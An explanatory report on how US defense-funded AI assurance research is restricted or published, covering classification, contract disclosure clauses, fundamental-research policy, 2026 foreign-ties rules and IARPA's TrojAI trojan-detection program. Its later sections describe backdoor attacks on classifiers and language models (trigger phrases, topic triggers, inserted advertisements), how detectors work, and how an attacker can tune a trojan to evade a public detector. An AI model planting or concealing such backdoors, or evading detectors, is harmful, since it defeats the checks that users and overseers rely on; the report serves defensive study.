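# Secrecy and publication of defense-funded AI assurance research

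## The steps between a defense-funded finding and publication

AI assurance is research and testing meant to show whether an AI system behaves as intended, including under attack. Some of this work in the United States is defense-funded, meaning that the Pentagon, an intelligence agency or the agency responsible for nuclear weapons pays for it. (The Pentagon is the Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025.) Officials call the companies, universities and laboratories that do the work "performers". Performers publish some results with data and code, but other results stay inside the government or with its contractors. The civilian safety community, meaning researchers in universities, nonprofits, AI companies and civil agencies who study AI safety without access to restricted defense results, can use only the results that become public.

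### Hidden behaviors in a model

A good part of assurance research concerns trojans, or backdoors, which are behaviors hidden in a model that appear only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. In the usual example, described in *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020), an attacker with access to a traffic-sign classifier's training data adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, each labeled "speed limit sign". The classifier learns to read ordinary signs correctly but to classify stop signs with yellow squares as speed limit signs. It passes an ordinary test because no sign in the test has a yellow square.

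In *BadNets* (2017), researchers trained three sign classifiers, each with a different trigger about the size of a Post-it note (a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower). Each classifier mistook more than 90% of the stop signs carrying its trigger for speed-limit signs. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the classifier labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They also found neurons dedicated to registering the trigger, a trace that a detector might look for. NIST (2025), the federal standards institute, notes in its glossary of attacks on machine learning that the trigger has to be rare in normal use. Otherwise the model would misbehave often enough to make its users suspicious.

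Trojans are one of several concerns. Another is robustness, which is how well a model keeps working when its inputs change, whether by accident or because of an attacker. For example, a classifier that still recognizes a stop sign in the rain is robust to rain. A red team is a group authorized to attack a system to find its weaknesses.

Armies and intelligence agencies care about hidden behaviors in AI models because an enemy could plant one. *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), from IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, describes a model that sorts people into possible soldiers and civilians by whether they wear fatigues. A trojan could make the model classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. The buyer of such a model often cannot see how the seller trained it.

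Safety researchers worry more broadly that a model may behave well in tests and badly afterwards, whether or not anyone intended it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of IARPA's TrojAI program, includes a finding relevant to both defense and safety research. Models can develop trojan-like weaknesses without an attacker by learning a wrong shortcut from their data, such as always associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these "natural trojans" much like planted ones, and some of the program's methods can help find and fix ordinary safety flaws.

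### From contract to conference

Suppose the Pentagon hires a small company, with a university group as subcontractor, to build a trojan detector, a program that estimates how likely a trained model is to contain a trojan. After two years, the detector gives the right answer on most of the few hundred practice models the team trained, some with trojans and some without. It also flags the sign-reading model in a truck the Army already drives. The team wants to present the detector at a machine learning conference and put the code online.

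Classification, a label for controlled unclassified information (CUI), export rules, the contract, or the company itself can stop publication of a defense-funded finding. These steps have no fixed order, and officials may have settled some of them before the team had anything to publish.

Information is classified when the government has formally judged that its release would damage national security. *Executive Order 13526* sets three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, according to how grave the expected damage is. Only the president, the vice president and officials who hold a specific authority can make the original decision. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) at the National Archives reported 1,661 delegations of that authority across 19 agencies in its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). These officials record their decisions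 in classification guides, which staff apply to new documents, so officials may have settled the status of the truck finding before anyone built the detector. In fiscal year 2024, ISOO reviewed nine guides from the Commerce and State Departments and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and found eight deficient in some respect. Three gave no specific reasons for classifying or left too much of the decision to the user.

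CUI is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. An agency can apply the label without a formal finding that disclosure would damage national security. The Pentagon office that sponsored the work on the detector decides whether a document is CUI, and it should do so before distributing the document. The team should know from its contract how to identify CUI it produces and how to challenge a label, since ISOO (2026) requires agencies to give prime contractors that information. Anyone who wants to read a document labeled CUI needs what the DoD Office of Inspector General calls a lawful government purpose.

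Export rules limit which technology and software may go abroad or to a foreign national inside the United States. The State Department's rules mainly cover military items, and the Commerce Department's cover items that also have civilian uses. The sponsoring office checks new technical information for controlled content before release, but the team may need to check much sooner, for instance when a foreign doctoral student joins the project and asks for the source code.

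The contract is the last of the four steps, though the parties sign it first. A standard clause in DFARS, the Pentagon's supplement to the federal purchasing rules, is *Disclosure of Information* (2016). It bars a contractor from releasing even unclassified information about the contract without written approval from the contracting officer, who manages the contract for the government. The contractor must request approval at least 10 business days before release and must pass the requirement down to the university, which then sends its requests through the contractor. The clause exempts information already in the public domain. It also exempts fundamental research, which is basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, if the contracting officer has determined in writing that the work qualifies.

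The company can also decide on its own not to publish the paper. It may want to sell the detector or stay on good terms with the firm that makes the truck. Or it may not ask for approval because it expects the sponsor to refuse.

### Distribution statements

For a technical document that the Pentagon has paid for, the outcome shows up as a line on the cover. A distribution statement is a Pentagon marking that says who may receive the document. There are six, and the Department of Defense's *Distribution Statements on DoD Technical Information* (2023) fixes the wording and the audience of each:

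- A: anyone.
- B: employees of US executive branch agencies.
- C: those agencies and their contractors.
- D: the Pentagon and its own contractors, including holders of its grants.
- E: the Pentagon's military and civilian employees only.
- F: whoever the sponsoring office, or a higher Pentagon authority, approves case by case.

Statements B to E also carry a reason, a date and the name of the sponsoring office, so anyone who finds the document knows whom to ask. Nothing classified or export-controlled can carry Statement A. The results of contracted fundamental research normally carry it, except in rare cases where they would probably disclose a military system's performance or a manufacturing technology critical to defense.

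The Pentagon's technical archive restricts reports that arrive without a distribution statement, treating them as Distribution Statement E. A restrictive statement stays in force until the sponsoring office changes it. The Department of Defense tells each office to review its documents and open them up when conditions permit, but this depends on someone having the time to do it.

Where practical, the sponsoring office is supposed to have a restricted report's title, abstract and keywords written so that the public can see them. An outsider may therefore learn that a study exists and what it was about, but have no way to judge whether its result was right.

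### Paper, code, weights, data and named systems

The team in the example has five things it might release. The sponsor can make a separate decision about each, because the rules on distribution statements cover software and data sets as well as written reports.

The paper explains the method and lets other researchers criticize it. With the code, they can run the detector on their own models. The practice models are the evidence for the reported accuracy, so outsiders cannot check it without those models' weights, the numbers learned in training. A good civilian laboratory could rebuild the detector from the paper alone, but if its version performed worse, it would not know whether the method or the rebuilding was at fault.

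Even when adversaries are not a concern, evaluators have a reason to withhold test data, because a developer who has seen the test can tune a detector to pass it. Keeping the data secret makes the published scores more believable. Majurski and colleagues report that evaluators in the TrojAI program ran submitted detectors against sequestered data and posted the scores on a public leaderboard.

The remaining finding, about the alarm on the Army truck, concerns a named system, and it is the one officials have most reason to restrict. The Department of Defense allows them to restrict information on vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure, including vital warfighting capabilities, if that information is not already public. They may also restrict test results on commercial products or military hardware when disclosure might unfairly help or hurt the manufacturer. This second ground protects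 a company's market position, so it could apply even to a finding of no use to an enemy. However, the instruction on distribution statements does not by itself authorize officials to withhold unclassified evaluations of how military equipment performs from the public. They need an exemption under some other rule.

When possible, the sensitive part of a document is supposed to go into a separate annex so that the rest can circulate. The published paper on the detector would therefore most likely leave out the truck. All its accuracy figures would come from practice models the team built, and readers would see no sign that the detector had been tested on a real system.

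### The dispute over release

The argument for restriction is that a published weakness can help an attacker. The stop-sign attack requires access to the training data and a Post-it note, and the paper explains how to carry it out. In ordinary computer security, the finder often waits for a repair before publishing, but there may be no repair for trojans. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem and say that a defender still cannot be certain the model is clean after treatment. Publishing a detector is also risky because an attacker can run it on his own trojans and alter them until one evades it.

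The case for openness rests on the overlap between military and civilian systems. Developers of both use public data sets and models trained by third parties, and Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organization to vet all of that material. If a defense-funded team finds a weakness in a widely used model and does not disclose it, the weakness can stay unfixed in every civilian product built on that model, and an adversary may find it anyway.

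Openness also affects whether the results are correct. A detection technique that works on images often fails on language, so a detector that only its sponsor has tried may be much weaker than the sponsor believes. Although IARPA has many reasons for secrecy, it opened its data sets and leaderboard to outside researchers, arguing that attackers keep innovating and that talent is spread around the world. According to its final report, the program engaged the research community less than it had hoped to.

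The security argument for secrecy is strong for the truck, because the Army needs time to replace the sign reader and a civilian researcher loses little by not knowing which vehicle is affected. The argument is much weaker for the detector as a general method, because publishing it would help defenders a lot and outside testing is the best way to find its faults. A weakness in a commercial model that both the Army and many civilians use is a hard case. Publishing the weakness exposes all of these users at once, but withholding it leaves the civilians exposed without knowing it. A private warning to the developer helps only if the developer can fix the problem.

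### What outsiders cannot count

Nobody outside the government can count how many AI assurance results it withholds. Even general statistics on secrecy are scarcer than they were. Government-wide totals were still available for fiscal year 2016. infoDOCKET's *National Archives Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President* (2017) lists 39,240 original classification decisions and about 55.2 million derivative ones, in which staff apply an earlier decision to new material. Those totals did not reveal much about what was being withheld, because they count all secrets alike, while the Federation of American Scientists (2017) observed that some are of profound importance and many others are administrative or technical details.

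The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) then dropped its statistical summaries. ISOO's director, Mark Bradley, wrote in its *2018 Report to the President* that the office needed more uniform and accurate ways of collecting the information. In the *2019 Report to the President*, he announced an end to all "outdated and ineffective" collections. Even a perfect count of classification decisions would miss papers that contracting officers turned down or that companies never wrote.

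Outsiders can learn about this process from solicitations (public calls for proposals, which may set publication terms before work begins), the rules themselves, what agencies and performers release, and leaks. The solicitations and rules show what officials had the power to stop, but not how often they used that power. The few leaks are not a fair sample of what has not leaked.

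## The fundamental research rule and the contract clauses around it

Before university research starts, Pentagon officials decide much of what the researchers may publish. If they treat a project as fundamental research, the researchers can normally post papers without Pentagon approval; otherwise, the contract usually requires written permission for each release. This distinction comes from a Cold War directive that is still in force, and the Pentagon applies the distinction mainly through budget categories and one contract clause.

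### The 1985 directive

President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 in September 1985. The directive, titled *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985), covers research that federal agencies fund at colleges, universities and laboratories. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production, because companies and governments ordinarily restrict those results.

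A project's subject does not determine whether it counts as fundamental research. A study of hidden triggers in image classifiers can be fundamental research in a university laboratory and proprietary research at a company.

The directive responded to the Eastern Bloc's efforts to acquire American technology for military use. In 1982 the Pentagon and the National Science Foundation had sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study of the problem, chaired by Dale Corson, president emeritus of Cornell University. Corson's panel concluded that a significant amount of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little to this. The directive cites this finding, along with a warning that a bigger problem might develop as government, universities and industry worked more closely together.

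Under the directive, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". When national security requires control, agencies should control it through classification. Before awarding a grant or contract, an agency must decide whether to classify the research, and it must review its awards periodically. It may not restrict how researchers conduct or report unclassified fundamental research, except as federal statutes provide.

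The fundamental research rule protects researchers because a program manager cannot classify a paper merely out of unease about it. The drawback for security is that officials have few milder ways to restrict sensitive findings that do not qualify for classification.

*Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an early critique in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed to a loophole for further controls in the directive and its cover memorandum. The directive's stated exception mentions only statutes, but the Department of Defense's *Contracted Fundamental Research* (2008) widened it to include restrictions required by regulation or executive order. That leaves room for export regulations and the CUI label, neither of which involves classification.

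### Which money pays for the work

In May 2010 Ashton Carter, then the Pentagon's under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, instructed the military departments and defense agencies on how to apply the directive. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) wrote that his memo might help to discourage habitual secrecy in military-funded research. The Department of Defense's *Fundamental Research* (2010) repeats a definition from the 2008 memo that depends on the budget category paying for the work and, for applied research, on where the work takes place:

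- Category 6.1, basic research, is fundamental whether a university or a company does it.
- Category 6.2, applied research, is fundamental if researchers do it on a university campus. The exception for work likely to reveal a military system's performance or a critical manufacturing technology applies only if the parties have recorded the restrictions in the contract or grant.
- Category 6.3 and above, which covers later stages of development, is outside the definition. Officials may still choose to fund such research without restrictions on publication or staff, after consulting their lawyers, managers and budget officers.

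A trojan detector that a professor develops on campus with 6.2 money is therefore fundamental research by default, while the same detector developed in a company's laboratory is not. This is a crude way to sort research by risk, since the two resulting papers could be identical, but it lets the parties know whether the work counts as fundamental before anyone has done an experiment. Carter wanted program managers to identify fundamental research before they issued a solicitation, so that bidders would know the terms. DARPA, for example, treats its SABER program, which tests attacks on military AI systems, as non-fundamental research.

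Carter expected controls on campus research to be rare. He directed the heads of the military departments and defense agencies to personally review each decision to impose controls and confirm that a statute, regulation or executive order required it.

The memo also bears on prepublication review, in which a sponsor examines a paper before release. The sponsor can comment on the paper in a courtesy review, but can stop it only in an approval review. An approval review is therefore a restriction on publication, and Carter told officials not to manage fundamental research in a way that made it subject to such restrictions. He allowed exceptions in extremely rare cases, if senior management approved.

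A project can also lose the legal benefits of being fundamental research if its sponsor has too much control. Carter warned officials not to structure awards so that they fell under export controls. *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the Commerce Department's exemption for fundamental research applies only if the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A professor who gives her sponsor a veto over her paper may therefore lose the exemption. A foreign student may then need a license to work with the technology, which would reduce the openness that makes a university laboratory useful.

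### The disclosure clause

A policy memo does not by itself change what a researcher's contract requires. The clause that matters most is DFARS 252.204-7000, *Disclosure of Information*. Contracting officers insert it when a contractor will see or produce unclassified information that may be sensitive and inappropriate for public release. *Federal Clauses that May be Problematic*, a guide from the University of Texas at El Paso, describes the clause as part of the standard contract text at many defense agencies and a continuing problem for many universities. Apart from its exceptions for public information and fundamental research, the clause requires written approval each time a contractor releases information about the contract or any related program to anyone outside its own organization. Read literally, this covers sending a draft to a colleague at another university or a submission to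 a conference's anonymous reviewers, as well as publishing a paper. The contractor must request approval at least 10 business days before the release and identify the information, the medium and the purpose. The exception for fundamental research applies only if the contracting officer has determined in writing that the project qualifies and the project involves no "covered defense information".

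The 10-day requirement applies only to the contractor. The clause sets no deadline for the contracting officer to answer and does not treat silence as consent, so an unanswered request has the same effect as a refusal. It also does not list acceptable grounds for refusing or provide an appeal.

The written determination exempts a project from this process. The sponsoring office has to define the project and negotiate it with the contractor and the people who will do the research. Under the guidance that accompanies the clause, the determination can cover the whole contract or only a specified part of the statement of work, and the contract must record it. Officials make the determination when they add the project to the statement of work, either before the award or in a later modification. A researcher who finishes her paper and then discovers that her project has no determination may therefore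 need a contract modification, not just an email from the program manager.

Covered defense information is, roughly, CUI that the Pentagon supplies for the contract or that the contractor produces or handles in performing it. It includes technical information with a military application that would qualify for one of the restrictive distribution statements, B to F. The test is somewhat circular, because under the policy officials should leave results unrestricted if the research is fundamental, but under the clause the research cannot be fundamental if it involves results that officials would restrict. A cautious official who expects some results of a trojan study to need a restrictive statement has a reason to withhold the fundamental research determination for the whole study. The obvious remedy is to split the statement of work so that restrictions apply only to the sensitive task.

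The Department of Defense (2013) amended the clause to address fundamental research in a rule that took effect in August 2013, almost 28 years after Reagan's directive.

The clause then survived the rewriting of federal purchasing rules that began in 2025. Two executive orders had directed agencies to remove unnecessary provisions, and the Pentagon issued new text for its contracting officers to use until it amends the regulations. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40*, in effect since February 1, 2026, moved the instructions for using the clause to a new part of the rules. The clause still carries its October 2016 date, and its wording matches the version in force in November 2025 apart from references to other provisions (Department of Defense, 2025). The new part has since been revised twice. The first revision, the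 Department of War's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40*, added a subpart on prohibited sources and made minor corrections. The second, in July 2026, dealt with matters such as cybersecurity certification and the treatment of Alibaba as a Chinese military company (Department of War, 2026).

### One professor, three subcontracts

Suppose a professor studies trojan detection with 6.2 funding as a subcontractor to a defense firm. She and her students do all their work on campus, where she is to develop detection methods and test them on models her students train. The firm is to run the best method on Army systems. She wants to submit a paper to a conference and post the code and the practice models the same day.

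In the first version, the contracting officer has determined in writing that her task is fundamental research, and the contract records this. She can publish the paper, code and models without approval. The firm can send comments, but it cannot stop her under the disclosure clause. To restrict publication, the Pentagon would have to classify the work or find another law, regulation or executive order that required the restriction. However, the determination covers only her part of the statement of work, so if the firm tells her that the detector raised an alarm on an Army truck, she cannot put that in the paper.

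In the second version, the work and the money are the same, but nobody wrote the determination. Her research is still fundamental by the categories in Carter's memo, but the contract requires her to get permission to publish it. At least two working weeks before she submits the paper to the conference, she has to send a request to the firm, which forwards it to the contracting officer. The contracting officer can block the paper by refusing or not answering, and the firm can delay it by not forwarding the request. If she misses the conference deadline, she may have to wait months for another one, even though no official ever judged her results to be sensitive.

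She can cite the memo and ask for a contract modification, but the firm and the contracting officer would have to cooperate. In the meantime, a university might treat her project as "restricted." UTEP uses that label in its guide for any project that involves covered defense information and lacks written approval or certification from the contracting officer that the results are fundamental research.

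In the third version, the contracting officer has made the determination, but the firm has copied the restrictions of its own contract into her subcontract without the exception for fundamental research, so she needs the firm's consent for every release. Carter had told officials to make sure that Pentagon restrictions on a prime contract (here, the firm's contract with the government) did not flow down to researchers doing fundamental research under a subcontract. She therefore has a good case for removing the term, but until the firm agrees, it can block her paper even though the government has no objection.

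Her position is weaker if the firm added the restriction, perhaps to protect a product it plans to build on her detector. Carter's instruction concerned restrictions that the Pentagon imposes, not a company's commercial terms. Accepting the firm's veto may also undermine the claim that her research is fundamental, since the 1985 definition excludes proprietary research. The best time to object is before the university signs the contract.

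### Company practice

Public documents show that companies pass the disclosure clause on. Textron Systems, a defense manufacturer, has posted agreement terms that include a version "tailored" from the DFARS clause. It replaces the contracting officer with an "agreement officer" but keeps the ban on release and the exception for fundamental research. A professor who received this version with a written determination would be in the first position above, not the third. One company's terms don't show how often other companies drop the exception.

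UTEP's list includes other clauses that can have a similar effect. One bars a contractor from publishing data it produces for the government's internal use. UTEP advises its staff to have this clause removed from contracts for basic and applied research. Another lets the government change a project's security classification during the contract. An alternate version of this clause allows an educational institution to terminate the contract if it cannot comply, but terminating does not help it publish the research. A third, from the Army Research Laboratory, requires approval of foreign persons who work under the contract. The list does not show how often these clauses have stopped a paper.

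Proprietary claims and legal review inside companies are harder to document. A company's lawyers may check a paper for trade secrets, inventions the company wants to patent, or information belonging to a customer. Companies seldom publish records of these reviews, so general claims about how often lawyers delay or stop AI assurance papers rest on anecdote.

Federally funded research and development centers, which outside organizations run for government sponsors, leave more visible evidence of review. Their papers often carry a release number, which shows that a reviewer cleared that version for the public. The number does not show what the reviewer removed, and papers that failed the review cannot be counted this way because they have no public number.

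The standard nondisclosure agreement for access to classified information also binds staff with security clearances personally, even after they leave the job. If they are unsure whether something is classified, they must check before disclosing it. Some agreements for intelligence work also require them to submit relevant writing for review. A professor who once worked on a classified project about attacks on AI may therefore need approval to publish a later paper on a similar subject, even if her current contract places no limits on publication. The evidence on how often this discourages people from writing is, again, mostly anecdotal.

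### The 2026 rules on foreign ties

In 2026 the Pentagon tightened its rules on fundamental research but kept the 1985 policy. The new measures mostly restrict who may take part in the research, and they do not give the sponsor a general right to approve papers.

The first step was a January memo from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of Jan 12, 2026* (2026) reported that the memo tightened restrictions on work with certain foreign entities and increased annual security reviews. The Department of War's announcement, *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*, also lists a shared repository of risk reviews and plans for automated vetting of researchers. The stated aim is to protect research from foreign influence and intellectual property theft.

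In March the Department of War (2026) issued a new version of its risk matrix, a table that officials use to decide whether a proposal for fundamental research needs safeguards or is ineligible for funding. One prohibition in the matrix comes from the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which bars the Pentagon from funding a university to do fundamental research in collaboration with an institution on the Section 1286 list. The list is named after a provision of an earlier defense act. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reported that the July 2026 edition had 130 academic and research institutions in China, Russia and Iran. An assistant secretary can waive the ban for a particular grant or contract in the interest of national security.

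The Pentagon's policy goes further than the statute. It bans collaboration on a funded project with any entity on any of 13 government lists, which also cover companies under sanctions and export restrictions. The previous risk matrix used four lists, according to Northwestern University's *Department of Defense Issues Updated Risk Matrix for Fundamental Research* (2026). The ban also covers equipment from those entities. Pentagon representatives confirmed to universities that it applies to individual projects under future awards, not to a whole campus.

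If the professor in the example proposed to work on trojan detection with a colleague at a listed university, her proposal would now be ineligible unless she obtained a waiver. The Pentagon also requires measures to reduce the risk if she has published in the last five years with someone whose institution is on a list when officials review her proposal, even if the institution was not listed when the paper came out. Officials are not supposed to reject a proposal because of co-authorship alone. The matrix does not count enrollment as an undergraduate or graduate student as an affiliation.

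These rules affect publication indirectly. Northwestern expects the Pentagon to require grant numbers in all publications, which would make it easier to connect a paper to its funding and its authors' foreign ties. A researcher who wants future grants may also decline to write a paper with a Chinese colleague, although the rules allow it. But none of these measures requires a permitted team doing fundamental research on trojans to submit its paper for approval.

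In August, the Department of War (2026) ordered 30 American academic institutions to audit their ties with entities on the Section 1286 list and with organizations linked to rebranded Confucius Institutes, the Chinese government's cultural centers. The institutions had to assess whether sensitive or export-controlled research had been exposed, end problematic partnerships and report by August 31, or risk losing eligibility for future federal research funding. The announcement did not name the schools (Fortune, 2026), but Physics World reported that Harvard was one of them.

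All 30 audited universities had dealt with their ties to the foreign entities in question by October, according to the Pentagon's account in *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026). The audits led to more than 80 termination-related actions. Some were precautionary and involved entities not on the list, so the order had effects beyond its formal terms. The Pentagon praised seven universities for doing more than it required.

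The security argument is that an adversary's military could benefit from research that American taxpayers fund. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported in September 2025 that about 1,400 papers from the previous two years involved collaboration with Chinese entities. In more than 700 of them, the partners had ties to China's defense research and industrial base. In *Fortifying Technologic Innovation in National Defense*, a National Defense University commentary, Giordano and DiEuliis (2026) argue that security and innovation are equally basic to national defense.

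Experts told Times Higher Education that the steady erosion of research ties between the United States and China harms both countries (*Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’*, 2026). Mayer Brown describes a proposed amendment that would have gone further by making universities track some researchers after they left and report their later work with designated foreign entities. Congress did not enact it.

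The committee's figures measure how common these partnerships were, but not how much they helped the Chinese military. Anyone can read a published paper, so a ban on co-authors does little to keep its contents from China. The stronger argument for a ban is that collaborators learn things before they are published, and things that never are. A partner on a trojan-detection project would see unfinished code and failed experiments, and might learn which weaknesses the sponsor worries about most. In the January memo, Michael promised a damage assessment of selected cases, which could provide better evidence of actual losses if the Pentagon publishes it.

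## TrojAI, a trojan-detection program run in public

IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, settled most of the publication questions for its TrojAI program before choosing teams to build trojan detectors. The funded teams published more than a hundred papers, NIST released thousands of test models, and the detectors' scores appeared on a public web page. Because TrojAI had so few barriers to publication, it is a good case for studying how much civilian researchers gain when a sponsor wants its results to circulate.

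### The terms of 2019

IARPA posted a draft announcement for TrojAI on December 7, 2018, and gave companies until January 4 to comment, according to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA seeks industry input on TrojAI BAA* (2018). The U.S. Army Research Office published the final terms on May 2, 2019, in its *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019). The Army office ran the competition with IARPA, so the Pentagon's rules for research awards applied to a program that served the intelligence agencies.

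Every proposal had to address "unclassified fundamental research". The Army office also sought only basic research, which counts as fundamental under Pentagon policy. The announcement does not require performers to submit their papers for approval. An individual contract could still have included the disclosure clause, but a performer who asked for a written determination that its work was fundamental research could have cited the sponsor's announcement.

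Besides papers, IARPA asked for the detectors' source code, with documentation, in a public repository such as GitHub, under a license that would let anyone reuse it. It also planned a shared Slack workspace and mailing list for the performers, and promised in the announcement that these records would become public after the program ended. Such records can show outsiders the ideas a team tried and dropped, which papers usually leave out.

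Foreign universities could apply. The Army office asked contract bidders, but not grant bidders, to state whether the arms-export rules covered their work. It also excluded research to invent new trojan attacks, but allowed the testers to use any attack that someone else published.

The Army office expected to support only eight to ten senior researchers for a fifth of their time, and 16 to 20 graduate students and postdocs a year, for two years. Work began in 2020, and IARPA extended it in 2022 to cover more kinds of AI and the removal of trojans. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists 28 data sets, the last from December 2024. The final report followed in January 2026.

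### A public contest with hidden test models

Four organizations led the research teams: the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, the defense contractor Peraton and the research institute SRI International. IARPA's web page for the program, *TrojAI*, lists them along with four testing partners: NIST, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories.

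The program ran in rounds, each devoted to one kind of model. In a typical round, the testers trained several hundred models and planted trojans in about half of them. They published some of the models as a training set, so that teams could see examples of clean and trojaned models. They kept back a test set for the official scores and usually a holdout set.

A team packed its detector into a container, a single file that bundles a program with all the software it needs, and uploaded it to Google Drive. NIST's server checked for new files about every ten minutes, copied each new container onto a virtual machine, disconnected that machine from the network and ran the detector on the hidden models. NIST then posted the score on the public leaderboard and sent the logs only to the team. Researchers outside the program could also enter, but they had to name a contact at their institution because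 NIST was running their code on government computers.

Reese and colleagues give several reasons for hiding the test models from the teams. A researcher with access could have studied each model by hand and entered the right answer, but the aim was a detector that worked without help. Hiding the models also simulated the situation of a buyer who receives a model from a supplier and knows little about its training.

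The holdout set guarded against gradual overfitting to the test set. Teams could submit roughly every 12 hours and saw a new score each time, so a team could fit its detector to the test set by keeping every change that raised the score, without ever seeing the models in it. A detector that did well on the test set and badly on the holdout set had probably been tuned in this way.

This kind of secrecy protects a measurement, so it needs to last only while teams are submitting detectors. Outsiders could still read the rules of each round, download the training models and inspect the testing system's code, which NIST published.

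The program had to change its scoring. At first it used cross-entropy, a penalty based on the probability the detector gave to the wrong answer. A detector that always answered 50% scored 0.693, and IARPA's original goal for a balanced round was to halve that. But cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes severely. The penalty for calling a clean model 90% likely to contain a trojan is 2.3, and the penalty for calling it 100% likely is infinite. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities, for example by never answering with exactly 0 or 1, which improved their scores but not their ability to find trojans.

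The testers eventually made ROC-AUC the main measure. ROC-AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector gets 1.0, and guessing gets 0.5. ROC-AUC measures only how well the detector ranks the models, not whether its probabilities are realistic.

Even a detector with a high ROC-AUC can raise mostly false alarms when trojans are rare. Suppose a buyer scans 1,000 models, 20 of which have trojans, using a detector that catches 95% of trojans and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. It will raise 19 correct alarms and 49 false ones. The 2019 announcement proposed rounds in which only 2% of models had trojans, but about half of the models the testers built over the whole program had them.

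### What the testers released

The testers built 19,264 models for the rounds, with about 3.3 terabytes of weights, and had another 28,235 models left over. NIST made the leftover models public too, in *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (May 2025). Some were extras, and others had failed a round's entry requirements because they were inaccurate or their trojans did not work reliably. NIST warns that the leftover collection is not of high quality and tells users to check the data supplied with each model.

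The leftovers are useful because they include inaccurate models and models with unreliable trojans. Real suppliers may deliver both, but a contest that accepts only accurate models with dependable trojans cannot show how detectors handle them. However, Reese and colleagues' inventory of the leftovers includes no large language models. NIST had trained 209 models for its first language-model round, in April 2024, and used only 24. The inventory thus leaves out most of the models that safety researchers would probably have wanted.

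Even in the official rounds, only 194 of the 19,264 models, or 1%, are large language models. Another 6,790 classify images, and 6,882 do older language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive.

### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

Most of the successful detectors used one of two methods. The first, weight analysis, looks for traces of a trojan in the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The team at the International Computer Science Institute summarized the weights in each layer with statistics such as the average, the spread and the largest value. It then trained an ordinary classifier on these statistics from models known to be clean or trojaned, and used the classifier to judge new models.

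Weight analysis can be very fast because it does not have to run the suspect model on any inputs. The institute's detector took about ten minutes to analyze an entire round of small models that recognize malicious PDF files, with an ROC-AUC of 0.99. It scored 0.95 on a round of question-answering models but only 0.75 on models that locate objects in pictures, and analyzing those took more than a day.

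The method gets weaker as models grow. A small network has to change some of its weights noticeably to hold a trojan, while a large one can spread the change over so many weights that none stands out. Larger models also yield more statistics, so the classifier needs more training models to learn which statistics matter. But the testers released only 12 training models in the first language-model round and 11 in a later one, down from 1,000 in the first image round. They cut the numbers partly on purpose, to make the contest more realistic, since a buyer may have nothing to compare a model with.

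Trigger inversion, the second method, works backwards from the misbehavior. For each class in an image classifier, the detector searches for a small patch that would make the model wrongly assign a set of ordinary pictures to that class. If a tiny patch is enough for one class while the others need large changes, the patch may approximate a planted trigger. The search is slow, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the contest, especially as the models got larger.

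The search is harder in text than in images because a detector can change a pixel's color slightly and see whether the model's answer moves in the right direction, but it can't make a similarly small change to a word. Performers found a partial way around this by searching over blends of words and then looking for real words close to the result. Large language models also have a very large number of candidate phrases, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 33 trillion phrases of three tokens. It may also be unclear which output to search for, because a language model can go wrong in far more ways than a sign classifier with five possible answers.

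Researchers have also built trojans that are triggered by a topic, such as computer science, however the user words the question. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete for today's largest models because there are so many possible inputs and the new attacks are so subtle.

Four teams got perfect scores in the first language-model round, but the trojans in that round were unusually easy to find. One trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer", which appeared so often in training that the model would complete it when given only the word "mercury". A detector could therefore look for phrases that the model had memorized. For a later round, the testers trained models to answer a question correctly and then add an advertisement for a made-up product. The models generated new advertisements to suit the question, so there was no fixed response to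 search for, although the trigger was still an exact word or phrase.

### Probes that recognize an active trojan

One of the program's most useful results for safety researchers came from outside the contest. Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute tested whether they could tell from a language model's internal activity that its trojan had just been activated. Their chapters carry the sort of release number that federally funded centers put on their papers.

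As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers that represents what it has read so far. The researchers gave trojaned models two sets of texts, one with the trigger inserted. For each layer, they averaged the numbers separately for the texts that set off the trojan and for all the others. The difference between the two averages points from normal behavior toward trojan behavior. They then classified new texts with a linear probe, which measures how far a text's numbers lie in that direction.

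The experiment used 40 of the 209 models from the April 2024 round, with probes trained for every trojan in each model. At the best layer for each trojan, the probes had a median ROC-AUC of 0.993 and a mean of 0.935.

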